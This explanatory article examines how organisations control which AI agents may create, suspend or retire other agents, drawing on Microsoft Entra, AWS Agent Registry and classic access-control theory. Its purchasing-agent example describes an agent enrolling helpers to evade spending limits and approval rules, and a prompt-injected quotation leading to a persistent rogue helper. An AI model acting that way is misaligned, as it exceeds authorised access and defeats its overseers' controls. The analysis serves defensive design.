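# Controlling which AI agents may create, quarantine or deprecate other agents

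## Agents, identities and registries

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. An organisation with several agents has to decide who may add, suspend or retire one. Companies have long made the same decisions about employees' accounts and ordinary software. Agents complicate these decisions because an agent with the right tools and permissions can itself add, suspend or retire other agents, and may end up with access that nobody meant it to have.

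In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) break an agent's loop into steps. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. A chatbot that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent in this sense, and neither is a fixed sequence of model calls. They also count every running instance as a separate agent, even where many instances share one specification, so a company with a single specification may be running hundreds of agents.

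The person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts is its principal. (Microsoft, whose product supplies most of the examples below, also uses "principal" for a kind of record in its directory of accounts. The two senses have little to do with each other.)

An agent, called the parent, can start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of a task. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, each subagent has its own instructions, tools and permissions, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. It also has its own context window, the text the model works from. Anthropic explains that a research subagent can read dozens of files and send only its final message back to the parent, which keeps the parent's context uncluttered. Several subagents can run at once, so independent subtasks take only as long as the slowest one.

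Most organisations seem to have ended up with many agents less deliberately than these engineering reasons suggest. When Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found that companies had plenty of agents but rarely built them to work together. Coding tools that delegate subtasks were the exception. Elsewhere, staff had taken up research and scheduling assistants, suppliers had put agents into everyday office software, and some customer-service systems had a router agent that passed each query to a specialist. Reid and colleagues consulted only a selection of firms and call the result a snapshot. If it is roughly right, many organisations are acquiring agents faster than anyone is listing them.

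### Process, identity, credential, registry entry

A company that has "added an agent" may have done any of four things. It may have started a process, so the loop is running on some machine. It may have created an agent identity, the account that other systems use to recognise the agent and decide what it may do. It may have issued a credential, which is the secret, certificate or token that the agent uses to prove its claim to that identity. Or it may have added an entry to a registry, a catalogue of agents with their owners, descriptions and status.

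In practice, a running agent, an identity and a registry entry can exist separately. A process can run on an employee's borrowed login, with no identity of its own. An identity can stay in a directory for months with no process using it. A registry entry can describe an agent that has never had an account.

Microsoft's platform is an example of this last case. Entra is Microsoft's directory of accounts, and its Entra Agent ID component holds identities for agents. The registry belongs to a different product, Agent 365. Microsoft describes Agent 365 as the place to discover and manage every agent in the organisation, and Entra as the place to manage identities and access. The split used to be harder to see because Entra's administration pages had their own registry, which Microsoft retired on 1 May 2026 (Microsoft, *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*, 2026).

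Researchers at Semperis, a security company, manually sent two registrations to Microsoft's agent registry API, one with an agent identity's ID and one without. The API accepted both, and both records appeared in the administration console, but only the first had a link to an Entra Agent ID. Registering an agent therefore did not create an identity for it. This is consistent with Microsoft's API reference page, which lists a display name and either an owner or a managing application as required, but does not mark the agent identity field as required.

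Microsoft treats such entries as normal and calls them "registry-only agents". It says the agent may still be going through onboarding or may use another identity provider. Microsoft also warns that older templates for agent identities may be missing from the registry until someone registers them. The registry is therefore not a reliable list of everything that can log in, because it may include agents that can't and omit some that can.

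Two different permissions control who may add agents. Semperis needed one to write registry entries, which only list agents in a catalogue. Creating something that can authenticate requires the other, which Microsoft attaches to a different object.

That object is the agent identity blueprint, a template that Entra uses to create agent identities of one type and that also holds their credentials. Microsoft states that agent identities "don't have credentials of their own". Software uses the blueprint's credentials to obtain tokens for all the identities created from it, so one secret can authenticate many accounts. (On another page, Microsoft describes each agent as having its own credentials, but a few paragraphs later it places those credentials on the blueprint.)

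Vault, HashiCorp's widely used store for secrets, links registry records to identities more tightly. According to HashiCorp's *Agent registry*, each record maps to exactly one Vault identity, and Vault will not create a record for an identity that does not exist, so no agent can exist only in the registry. But an agent that has an identity and is never registered counts as an ordinary, non-agent client and escapes the rules that Vault reserves for agents. The registry can also list only agents that have a Vault identity, whereas Microsoft's can at least show an administrator agents whose accounts are elsewhere.

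### From request to deletion

Managing an agent begins with a request, which does not itself change what anyone can access. In Entra, the developer uses the blueprint to list the permissions that agents of its type will need. Microsoft states that this list grants no permissions; its purpose is to show an administrator what the developer wants. The requester is usually a developer or a business team, but it can also be software. According to Microsoft, an agent that already has an identity can request further access for itself, or its human sponsor can request it on the agent's behalf.

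Once an administrator consents to a blueprint's permissions, Entra can pass them to every identity under that blueprint. An approval therefore often covers a class of agents, including ones that do not exist yet. In its announcement of the product, Microsoft presents this as the main attraction for large numbers of agents, since a blueprint is approved once and every agent made from it inherits the settings. Organisations could give the power to approve to a central administrator, the owner of the data the agent would access, or an automatic policy.

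To create an agent identity, a service sends Entra a request with the client ID of a blueprint (the agent's template), the blueprint's credentials and a permission called AgentIdentity.CreateAsManager. Microsoft says the only operation a blueprint can perform in a customer's directory is to provision or deprovision agent identities. A person has therefore approved the blueprint, but a program creates the identity. Some of Microsoft's own tools for building agents create identities automatically. An organisation can set Copilot Studio, for instance, to do this for each new agent. Microsoft says every agent identity also needs at least one sponsor, a person who answers for it but has no technical control over it.

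During use, only tokens and logs change. According to Semperis, when an agent works on its own, the software sends the blueprint's credentials to Entra, gets back an intermediate token, swaps that for an access token in the agent identity's name, and presents the access token to the target system. When the agent works on behalf of a person, that person's token also goes into the exchange, which ties the action to a human principal. The power at this stage lies with whoever sets the rules for issuing tokens and whoever runs the target system.

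Agents' permissions, owners and settings also change after enrolment. Owners handle the technical side. In Microsoft Entra, an owner can be a person or a service principal (a program's account), so software can be authorised to reconfigure an agent. According to Microsoft, Entra notifies an agent's sponsor when time-limited access is about to expire. The sponsor may ask for an extension, but if they do nothing, the agent loses the access. If the sponsor leaves the company, their manager takes over the role.

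Quarantine is reversible isolation, usually done in Entra by disabling the agent's identity. The account stays in the directory but can no longer authenticate. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, anyone with the Agent ID Administrator role can do this for a single identity or a whole blueprint, and sponsors and owners can disable their own agents from a self-service page. More people can therefore stop an agent than approve one, which seems sensible.

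Deprecation means retiring an agent while keeping its record. Entra has no separate setting for it among these controls. Microsoft recommends disabling an agent for both temporary investigations and gradual decommissioning, so the two use the same technical state and differ only in the administrator's intention. The life-cycle policies that Microsoft describes also let an organisation set how long an agent may remain inactive before the system deactivates it automatically.

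Deletion removes the identity itself, but not immediately. When an administrator deletes a blueprint, a background task later deletes all the agent identities under it, and Microsoft warns that the delay can be hours or days. Deleted objects can be restored for 30 days and continue to use quota. A program that creates identities under its own permissions can have at most 250 per blueprint, and a deleted identity counts toward that limit until the deletion becomes permanent. Deleting an identity from the directory does not itself stop the agent's process, so the agent may still be running even if it can no longer obtain a new token.

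### Spawning and enrolling

Spawning means starting a subagent at run time. Enrolment means creating a new identity that other systems will accept, and the enrolment authority is the person, role or service with the power to do this. A parent can spawn a helper without enrolling it if the helper works under the parent's identity.

In Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building agents, agents share their project's identity until they are published, whether or not they are subagents. Microsoft explains that Foundry creates this identity when a developer creates the first agent in a project, and that the project's agents all authenticate with it. When one of them accesses a database, the account identifies the project but not the agent. Once the developer publishes an agent, Foundry gives it a blueprint and its own identity. An administrator can then grant that agent permissions that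 the project's other agents lack, or disable it and leave them running.

Enrolment is the more consequential act because any system that trusts the directory will accept the new identity without knowing who made it or why. The identity can also collect permissions separately from its creator; in Entra these may include group memberships, rights over applications and administrative roles, where an approver agrees. A helper that runs under its parent's account loses its access when someone disables that account, but an enrolled agent keeps its own access until someone thinks to remove it.

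Spawning still needs control, even where nobody outside the system can see it. A parent with one permission and twenty helpers can use that permission in twenty places at once. If they all present the same credential, an outside service cannot apply stricter rules to the helpers than to the parent, and its logs will not show which agent did what. Reid and colleagues therefore want identifiers that distinguish individual instances, and they argue that a new instance should generally get only a subset of its parent's permissions. They also describe a failure in which someone terminates the parent and its subagents keep running unseen as orphaned instances.

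Standards bodies have not settled whether every short-lived helper should have its own identity. In a draft for public comment from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether the data that make up an agent's identity should last only for a task or stay fixed, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They do not choose between the possible answers, but they list existing standards that might serve, including SCIM, for creating and removing accounts across systems, and SPIFFE, for giving running software a cryptographic identity. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and is still inviting more, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" stands for super intelligence.

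The main disagreement is over who should be allowed to enrol agents. Some would reserve this power for human administrators, while others would let agents enrol other agents within limits that someone else has set. A more permissive view would accept any agent that registers.

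## How creating an agent can expand privilege

Privilege expansion happens when an agent becomes able to do more than its principal authorised, either directly or through other agents it controls. Creating agents is an easy way to expand privilege because every step can look routine. The directory accepts a valid request, the new account gets a standard role, and the creator gains authority that nobody decided to grant it.

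*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a related fault, privilege escalation, as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires, whether a tool call or a message to another agent. An agent that enrols a helper it doesn't need has therefore escalated, even if the helper never does anything. If the user asked for the helper, enrolling it is not escalation, however much the two agents could do together. The paper concedes that a defender often does not know the minimal set in advance. Privilege expansion depends on what an agent could do rather than what it does, so an administrator can check for it before the agent acts.

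They also assume that agents escalate their privileges only when hostile input prompts them. A hijacked agent could use any of the routes below, but so might an agent that hasn't been hijacked and treats a spending limit as an obstacle to its task.

A hypothetical purchasing agent may spend up to 5,000 dollars per order. Larger orders need approval from a second account with purchasing rights. The company also limits each account to four unapproved orders a day, which caps its unapproved spending at 20,000 dollars a day. The agent can also enrol other agents. Without the daily cap, these helpers would add little, because the agent could already split a large purchase into many small orders.

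### Rights that the creator lacks

The purchasing agent cannot add firms to the company's list of approved suppliers. It asks the enrolment service for a new agent with a supplier-management role. The service checks that the purchasing agent may enrol agents, but not whether it holds the supplier-management role itself. The purchasing agent then tells the new agent to add a supplier, and orders from that supplier. The company presumably kept the two jobs apart so that nobody could both invent a supplier and pay it.

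A new agent can become what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its greater authority on behalf of a less privileged one. Ji and colleagues give an example from Android phones, where an app without permission to read the phone's location gets it through the system settings app. They also describe collusion, in which two apps combine their permissions. For example, an app that can read Gmail credentials but has no internet access can send them out through a second app that has internet access but cannot read the credentials itself.

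Attenuation, the rule that a new agent's authority may never exceed its creator's, prevents an agent from gaining privileges by creating a more privileged one. A looser rule might let the new agent hold different rights from its creator, up to some ceiling. Whoever sets that ceiling has to consider what the two agents can do together, since the combination could be harmful even if each looks harmless alone.

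SEAgent, a defence built by Ji and colleagues, accounts for such combinations. It attaches security labels to every agent, tool and database and blocks forbidden paths between them. No attack succeeded in their benchmark tests, which included confused deputies and untrusted agents. But the labels are static, so the operators of a platform where agents enrol other agents would still have to decide which person or program labels the new agents and, in effect, sets their rights.

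### One helper, then ten

A helper with exactly the purchasing agent's rights is still a gain if the company's limits apply to each account separately.

| Agents enrolled | Daily spending without approval | Largest order its own accounts can push through | Daily unapproved spending after the company disables the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| One | 40,000 | No limit | 20,000 |
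| Ten | 220,000 | No limit | 200,000 |
| Rule that blocks the gain | One budget for the agent and all its descendants | Approver answers to a different principal | Helpers lose access when their creator does |

No account breaks its own limit, so a monitor that checks accounts one at a time finds nothing wrong. Security researchers call one controller's use of many accounts a Sybil attack. The failures that Reid and colleagues examine include this kind, in which a population of agents gains a capability that no single agent has and no principal approved. The company can block it by charging every order to a budget that the whole family of agents shares, but it must know which accounts belong together. This is feasible in its own directory and much harder where other organisations run some of the agents.

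A single helper is enough to defeat the approval rule. The purchasing agent requests an order for 50,000, the helper approves it, and the system records the two accounts the rule requires, but the company doesn't get the second judgement it wanted. Requiring more approvers only means that the agent needs more helpers. A better rule requires the approver to answer to a different principal and bars approval by any account that the requester created or can instruct. A human approver is the obvious choice, provided that the human reviews each order before approving it.

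If the company notices on Monday morning and disables the purchasing agent, any enrolled helpers keep working. By Friday evening, one helper can spend another 100,000 without approval, and ten can spend a million. Ten helpers can also approve each other's larger orders. A single remaining helper has no partner to approve its larger orders unless it can also enrol agents.

Helpers created by an agent can keep their authority after that agent is disabled, which is a separate problem from orphaned instances. To remove this authority, a company can disable all the agent's descendants along with it, or issue helpers short-lived credentials that they can renew only while their parent is in good standing.

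### Blurred responsibility and existing accounts

Eleven accounts can form 55 different pairs of requester and approver, so an auditor who looks for the same two names on every large purchase may see nothing odd. The log will show which account placed an order, but perhaps not which agent created that account or on whose behalf. A sponsor field, like the one Entra requires, helps only if the named person knows about the agent, and they may not if a program filled in the field.

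Blurred responsibility makes the purchasing agent's other gains last longer, because an investigator has to reconstruct who created each agent, but it gives the purchasing agent no new rights. The enrolment service can prevent much of this by keeping its own record of each new agent's creator and principal, which the creator cannot edit.

Permission to create agents can also let its holder take over existing accounts. Creating an agent usually involves setting its credentials, owner and name. If a platform bundles these operations into one permission to manage agents, and doesn't restrict that permission to accounts the holder created, the holder can add a new secret to an existing account and log in as that account. Entra had a flaw of this general kind in one of its administrative roles. The danger is greater where one credential serves many identities, as with Entra's blueprints.

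In the purchasing example, the agent could approve its own order without creating a helper, by taking control of the finance department's approval agent. A quota on new agents would not prevent this, because no new agent is created. The platform has to separate permission to create accounts from permission to change them, and limit the latter to accounts that the permission holder legitimately controls.

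### The access matrix

Operating systems researchers studied a general version of this problem in the 1970s, with processes in place of agents. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system by its access matrix, which has a row for each subject, typically a process, and a column for each object, typically a file. Subjects are also objects, so each has a column as well as a row. The cell P[s, o] contains the rights, such as read, write or own, that subject s has over object o.

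Commands change the matrix. Each command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they all are, carries out a fixed list of operations. The model has six operations: enter a right into a cell, delete a right from a cell, create a subject, create an object, destroy a subject, and destroy an object.

"Create subject" adds an empty row and an empty column. The new subject has no rights over anything, and nothing has rights over it. Whatever authority it acquires comes from "enter" operations, often in the same command. In this notation, a careless enrolment command for the purchasing agent might look like this:

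```
command ENROL(parent, helper, directory, ledger)
  if enrol in (parent, directory)
  then
    create subject helper
    enter control into (parent, helper)
    enter order into (helper, ledger)
end
```

The condition tests whether the parent may enrol agents, but not whether it may place orders. A parent without the order right could therefore create a helper that has it. Adding "and order in (parent, ledger)" to the condition would prevent this. The problem comes from which rights the command tests for and grants, not from creation itself.

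Harrison and colleagues then ask whether, given a starting matrix and a set of commands, any sequence of those commands can put a particular right into a cell that did not contain it before. They call this the safety question. If such a sequence exists, the starting state "leaks" that right. Leaks are not necessarily bad, because any useful system lets people share access. Every enrolment that gives a helper the order right, for example, is a leak. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing the trusted subjects from the matrix before asking the question. In the purchasing case, this would mean removing the administrators and asking whether the remaining accounts could ever spread the order right among themselves.

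A right counts as leaked even if the same command deletes it immediately, because data could move while the right exists. The same applies to short-lived agents. If an agent is created, copies a file and is deleted between two checks of the directory, an administrator comparing those checks may find no change.

### Why creation makes safety undecidable

Harrison and colleagues prove that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system and every starting matrix. Their proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will eventually reach its final state. A Turing machine is a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

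In the proof, each subject stands for one cell of a Turing machine's tape. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is currently reading that cell, the machine's state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that changes these rights. When the machine moves past the used part of the tape, the command creates a new subject for the next cell. One chosen right can leak only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that always answered the safety question would therefore determine whether any given machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

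Harrison and colleagues point out that the result holds even for a single, suitably chosen set of commands, with only the starting matrix varying. The result depends on creation, which supplies the unlimited tape. *Safety Analysis of the Dynamic-Typed Access Matrix Model* (2000) likewise attributes undecidability mainly to the model's broad expressive power and to the unlimited number of new objects.

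Without the create operations, the matrix has a fixed size and finitely many possible states, so an algorithm can in principle check them all. But a matrix with just 10 subjects, 20 objects and 5 kinds of right has 1,000 yes-or-no entries and up to 2^1000 states, or about 10^301. Harrison and colleagues show that the problem without creation is complete for polynomial space, which probably means that any general method needs exponential time in the worst case. They note that the same difficulty remains in a real system with an upper limit on the number of objects. A quota on agents therefore makes the safety question answerable in theory, but answering it could still take impractically long.

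Harrison and colleagues also found a class of systems that allow creation and still have a decision procedure. Each command in these systems performs only one operation, so no command can both create a subject and give it a right. This restriction is severe because, as Sandhu (1992) observes in *The Typed Access Matrix Model*, a new subject then has no link to its creator, and one parent's children cannot be distinguished from another's. Harrison and colleagues did not think such systems very realistic.

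Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of them in the main undecidability proof. One was in the argument about how hard these one-operation systems are to check, for which they give a corrected proof. The other was in the step from asking whether a right can leak anywhere to asking whether it can leak for one particular object.

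### Take-grant: a new subject as go-between

A designer can also fix the rules in advance and study only those. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) took this approach with what became the take-grant model. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) analyses a version in which subjects and objects are points in a graph, and an arrow from x to y is labelled with the rights that x has over y. The "take" right over y lets x acquire any right that y has, and the "grant" right over y lets x give y any right that x has.

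Besides taking and granting rights, a subject can remove its own rights or create a new point and hold any rights over it. The new point starts with no rights over anything else, much as in the access matrix. However, the new point can pass rights between two others that could not otherwise exchange them.

Snyder illustrates this with subjects a, b and c. Subject a can grant rights to c, and c can grant rights to b. Subject a wants c's grant right over b, but a cannot take rights from c, and c cannot grant rights to a. So a creates a new point, d, over which a holds take and grant rights, and gives c the right to grant to d. Subject c then gives d its grant right over b, and a takes that right from d. Subject c has to cooperate, but it could not pass the right to a until a created d.

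A second construction in the same paper is closer to the purchasing problem. Snyder defines theft as acquiring a right without any original holder of the right granting it away. Suppose a subject already holds a right over a file but, under this definition, may not grant it to a third party. The subject also has the take right over another holder of the same file right. It creates a new subject and gives it the take right over that other holder and the grant right over the third party. The new subject then takes the file right from the other holder and grants it to the third party. This is allowed because the ban applies only to original holders, and the new subject is not one. An agent does much the same when it enrols a helper to get around a restriction placed on its own account.

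Snyder also asks how many subjects must cooperate before a right can reach a given place, and calls this number the conspiracy. He treats each subject as a separate user, so a transfer that needs two subjects is harder to arrange than one that needs only one. This assumption fails when one agent controls both subjects, for the same reason that the two-approver rule fails.

Because the take-grant rules are fixed, the safety question becomes easy. In a graph that contains only subjects, p can acquire a right over q exactly when some subject already has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows, pointing in any direction, connects that subject to p. A program can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create new subjects without limit. Unlimited creation therefore does not make safety undecidable by itself, but it does when combined with sufficiently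 flexible commands.

### Types and acyclic creation

Take-grant is fast because it allows only those four rules, but a real organisation may want others. Sandhu's typed access matrix keeps the general commands of Harrison and colleagues but gives every subject and object a permanent type at creation. The commands then specify which types can create which.

A set of rules can be checked by drawing an arrow from one type to another whenever a parent of the first type can take part in creating a child of the second. Creation is acyclic if no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. For instance, a purchasing agent might create a quote collector, and a quote collector might create a web reader, but neither could create a purchasing agent or a copy of itself.

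Sandhu proves that safety is decidable for acyclic systems in which commands only add rights. This restriction is fairly mild because a worst-case analysis can ignore the removal of a right if someone can restore it. Sandhu considers such reversible removal by far the most common form of revocation.

His procedure first applies each creating command once to every possible combination of parents, working from ancestor types down to descendant types. In one of his examples, this turns two starting objects into five. The procedure then runs all the other commands until the matrix stops changing. If the right in question has not appeared in the relevant cell by then, it can never appear there.

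The procedure works because one representative can stand in for any number of agents with the same ancestry. Commands in the model can test which rights are present, but they cannot count accounts or check that two accounts are different. So if the purchasing agent creates ten identical quote collectors, they can acquire no kind of access that one could not. The theorem covers only kinds of access, so it is consistent with the purchasing example, where the eleventh account was worth another 20,000 a day because the total depended on the number of accounts.

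Sandhu shows that the analysis is NP-hard even when creation is acyclic, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. The first stage of the analysis can also create exponentially many objects. He gives a restricted version, the ternary model, whose acyclic cases a program can check in polynomial time, and argues that these cases cover most practical policies of this kind.

A strict ban on cycles would stop an agent from starting copies of itself. An earlier model by Sandhu let a type create its own type if creation was attenuating, and safety remained decidable. This exception is useful for agents because a parent often needs several helpers of its own kind.

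The typed matrix also shows that a policy can deliberately give a child more access than its parent. Sandhu models a military policy under which the author of a document keeps control over who can read it. The author gives a colleague's account a right that does not let it read the document directly, but lets it create a confined subject that can. The confined subject can never write to anything or create anything, so it cannot pass the contents on. An agent platform could use the same arrangement for a helper that reads sensitive records, if it can block every way for the helper to pass on their contents, including its reply to its parent.

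### What the theorems do not show

No algorithm can decide for every policy whether it leaks a given right, but an engineer may still be able to prove that one agent platform's enrolment rules never do. Harrison and colleagues compare their result with one about formal grammars. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet people can write a grammar for a programming language and prove that it is unambiguous. They say explicitly that their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems.

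A proof of safety would not guarantee that the purchasing company's accounts stay within a daily order limit either. The matrix records whether an account may order, but not how much it has spent today. Sandhu notes that models without deletion cannot represent a right that expires after a fixed number of uses, and a daily order limit is roughly such a right.

Neither matrix model can directly express the rule "the approver must not be the requester's helper", because commands in both models can only test that a right is present. An administrator could instead mark independent approvers, and the command could test for the mark. The safety question is then whether an agent can ever obtain the mark for one of its own helpers.

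All these results also assume that the system enforces its rules. Sandhu makes this a condition of the analysis, which no longer holds if a program can bypass the component that checks access. For agent platforms, I expect bypasses and careless commands to matter more than undecidability.

### Active Directory's ten machine accounts

Long before anyone used language models as agents, Active Directory, Microsoft's directory for Windows networks, by default let any user who could log in add up to ten computers to the network. Employees could connect a new PC without waiting for an administrator.

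Adding a computer created an account for it that could authenticate to other systems much as a person's could. The user who added the computer also knew the account's password and could change some of its details. Enrolment therefore issued a new identity, although it was designed as a clerical task. The quota limited the number of accounts but not what someone could do with each, and an attacker with one employee's login usually needed only one computer account.

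In November 2021 Microsoft fixed two flaws that together could let an ordinary user become an administrator of the whole network. The directory did not properly check the names of computer accounts, and the service that issues login tickets could treat one account as another. In May 2022 Microsoft fixed a related flaw in its certificate service, which identified computers by a name that an account's creator could change. In each case the default quota gave an ordinary user the kind of account needed to exploit the flaws, though the quota itself was not the bug.

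To remedy this, Microsoft tightened the checks on names and tied tickets and certificates to an account's permanent identifier. Administrators could also set the quota to zero and give a small group the right to add computers. An employee with a new PC then had to ask someone in that group to connect it. The zero quota did not remove accounts that users had already created, so administrators had to review those separately.

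## The case for reserving enrolment to administrators

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. When the purchasing agent reads a supplier's quotation, it may therefore obey an instruction hidden in the quotation. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore all of them. People who want to reserve enrolment to administrators start from this weakness, because an agent without permission to enrol other agents cannot enrol one, whatever text it reads.

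The same reasoning applies to any dangerous power, but enrolment has effects that outlast the original mistake. Suppose instructions in the quotation lead the purchasing agent to enrol an "invoice checker" that can also place orders. Even if the company deleted the quotation and restarted the purchasing agent with a clean memory, the invoice checker would still have the instructions its creator gave it and an account that other systems accept.

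Under this view, a human approves each new identity and a named owner, who may be someone else, is responsible for it afterwards. The approver decides once whether the agent should exist, while the owner has to know, months later, what it does and whether anyone still needs it. An investigator who finds a strange account can then contact its owner.

Preventing agents from creating other agents also makes their access easier to analyse, because the undecidability result of Harrison and colleagues depends on the number of accounts being able to grow without limit. An administrator who wants to know what the purchasing agent could reach needs to consider only the accounts that exist today. However, a ban on creation does not stop two of those accounts from combining their rights.

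Under this view, an agent can still ask for a new agent, as long as someone else decides. It can also spawn subagents that work under its own identity.

The main weakness of reserving enrolment to administrators is that they also read text written by others. A hijacked agent can write a plausible request, and a busy administrator may grant it. The attacker then has to deceive a person as well as a model, which is probably harder but still possible. Administrators' accounts also become more attractive targets, and the flaw in one of Entra's administrative roles showed that these roles can be broader than their designers intended.

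### Who recommends it

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software security flaws, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025 that includes rogue agents and the abuse of identity and privileges. In one of its attack scenarios, an attacker registers a fake administrative helper in a company's internal registry, and other agents trust its description and send it privileged work. OWASP recommends short-lived permissions limited to a single task, and human approval for high-privilege or irreversible actions. This is a good argument for having a human approve an agent that can pay suppliers, but a weaker one for requiring approval of every agent, including those that can only read public web pages.

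NIST's general catalogue of security controls, *SP 800-53*, predates LLM agents. Under its account management rules, people or roles designated by the organisation must approve requests to create accounts. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI systems, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. An agent identity is a kind of account, so the natural reading is that somebody should approve it. But the catalogue also provides for automated account management, and it doesn't require a person to examine each request. The 2026 draft by Booth and colleagues doesn't settle the question.

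Software companies have gone further in their products than OWASP or NIST have in their guidance. Reltio, a data management company, has a separate approver role in its tool for building agents. According to Reltio's *Review and act on a publish request*, a request to publish an agent first triggers an automated scan of the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions). The request then joins a queue, and an approver reviews the scan results and the agent's configuration before deciding.

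Syngenta, an agricultural company and AWS customer, describes a similar policy. In AWS's launch post for Amazon's agent registry, a Syngenta architect says the company reviews and approves every capability before sharing it across the organisation. As a testimonial in a vendor's announcement, this is evidence of what Syngenta says it does, but not of how well the policy works.

In *AWS Agent Registry*, Arroyo argues for introducing a catalogue early, because it is much easier to do with eight agents than with fifty. He describes companies where separate teams built agents in parallel and sometimes duplicated one another's work.

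### How AWS Agent Registry handles approval

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, released AWS Agent Registry as a preview in April 2026. AWS (2026) announced general availability in five of its regions on 31 August. The registry is a private catalogue for one organisation. Its records can describe agents, reusable skills, or servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. There is also a custom record type for everything else.

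AWS's *Concepts and terminology* describes four roles. Administrators create registries, decide whether records need manual review, and control who has access. Publishers write and submit records for what they have built. Curators approve, reject or deprecate records. Consumers, who can be people or agents, search the catalogue. Administrators can also do everything publishers and curators can.

A record has five main states: draft, pending approval, approved, rejected and deprecated. It can also be briefly in a technical state, such as "creating". Each change of state requires a particular permission in AWS's access control system.

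| Change | Who makes it | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| New record becomes a draft | Publisher or administrator | CreateRegistryRecord |
| Draft becomes pending approval | Publisher or administrator | SubmitRegistryRecordForApproval |
| Draft becomes approved at once, if automatic approval is on | Publisher or administrator | SubmitRegistryRecordForApproval |
| Pending record becomes approved or rejected | Curator or administrator | UpdateRegistryRecordStatus |
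| Pending or approved record returns to draft after an edit | Publisher or administrator | UpdateRegistryRecord |
| Record becomes deprecated, from any state | Curator or administrator | UpdateRegistryRecordStatus |

A publisher whose record is rejected can correct it and submit it again. Deprecating a record removes it from search but does not by itself stop the agent it describes.

AWS recommends the four roles, but a company has to create them itself by writing permission policies. Kanno (2026), in *AWS Agent Registry has been released in preview!*, created and submitted a record, then saw an option to "approve" it in the console. Kanno worried that anyone could approve anything, but found that creation and approval use separate permissions, so a company can give developers the first and team leaders the second. Arroyo separated the permissions this way in a test with a fictional financial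 company, using a narrow policy for each role, and AWS blocked a publisher from approving their own record.

Both tests used the preview, but AWS still lists separate permissions for creating a record, submitting it and changing its status. AWS also supplies a ready-made policy, *AgentRegistryFullAccess*, that grants all three. A developer with that policy can create, submit and approve a record alone.

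Companies may hand out such broad policies because narrow ones are hard to get right. When Arroyo gave his administrator role only the registry permissions it seemed to need, AWS accepted the request to create a registry, but the registry then failed because the role could not create an identity for it. He solved the problem with the full-access policy of the time, which covered all of AgentCore, the wider AWS product for running agents.

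AWS created another risk when it renamed the registry's permissions in the move from preview to general availability. Its *Comprehensive registry migration guide* tells customers to update every policy that uses the old names. A company might have given developers broad access and then explicitly banned them from approving records. If it added the new full-access policy without rewriting the ban, the ban would still refer to the old permission and the developers could approve their own records.

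#### The automatic-approval switch

An administrator can turn off manual review for a whole registry, so that records are approved as soon as publishers submit them. In the preview, manual approval was the default, according to AWS's *ApprovalConfiguration*. The released version replaces the on/off setting with a list of rules. This could allow finer distinctions later, but the only rule in the migration guide is "APPROVE_ALL". An empty list keeps manual approval.

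AWS's *Key capabilities* suggests automatic approval for development environments that don't need manual review. This is reasonable, but it undermines AWS's assurance elsewhere that everything consumers find has been reviewed. Anyone who can change a registry's settings can also remove the need for review, so permission to change them needs as much protection as permission to approve.

#### Review outside the registry

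When a publisher submits a record for manual approval, the registry sends an event to EventBridge, an AWS service that passes messages between programs. AWS's *Notifications (Amazon EventBridge)* names the event "Registry Record State changed to Pending Approval". A company can use it to email a curator, open a ticket or start its own review software. After the review, the outside process sends the decision to the registry.

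AWS supplies the connection but no review process. It recommends, at a minimum, a check for duplicates, a security scan and approval by a human. The mechanism doesn't enforce human approval, because any program with the right permission can approve a record. Some companies will be tempted to have a language model approve records instead. That model would have to read descriptions written by the people and agents seeking approval, who could try to steer it through the text. This would return the decision to the kind of system that the administrator-only view is meant to exclude from it.

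In the preview, Arroyo found that every approval or rejection needed a written reason. He liked this because someone may ask in six months why the company approved an agent, though he admitted that a curator with fifty records to review is tempted to write only "ok".

#### Back to draft after an edit

If a publisher edits a record that is pending or approved, the record returns to draft and must be approved again. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Agent Registry in Preview to Govern AI Agent Sprawl* reports that Shinya Tahara, a solutions architect, encountered this while testing the preview, and warns that it would add friction for teams that update their agents often. AWS describes the same behaviour in the released product.

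This rule adds friction, but it stops a publisher from getting a harmless description approved and then replacing it with another. It protects only the record, however. If a developer changes an agent's code or system prompt but not its record, the registry has no edit to react to, and the agent may behave quite differently from its approved description.

### Permission to be found and permission to run

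Approval in AWS Agent Registry determines whether others can find an agent, not whether it can run. According to AWS, a developer who finds a suitable agent in the catalogue requests access through the organisation's own process and receives credentials separately. The registry can also detect agents that are already running on AgentCore and add them as drafts, so a draft can describe an agent that has been running for weeks.

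AWS's approval process governs catalogue entries, not enrolment. A company that wants administrators to control enrolment must also restrict who can create accounts and deploy agents. AWS says it plans to connect approval to the rules on which agents others may call, which would make approval more important.

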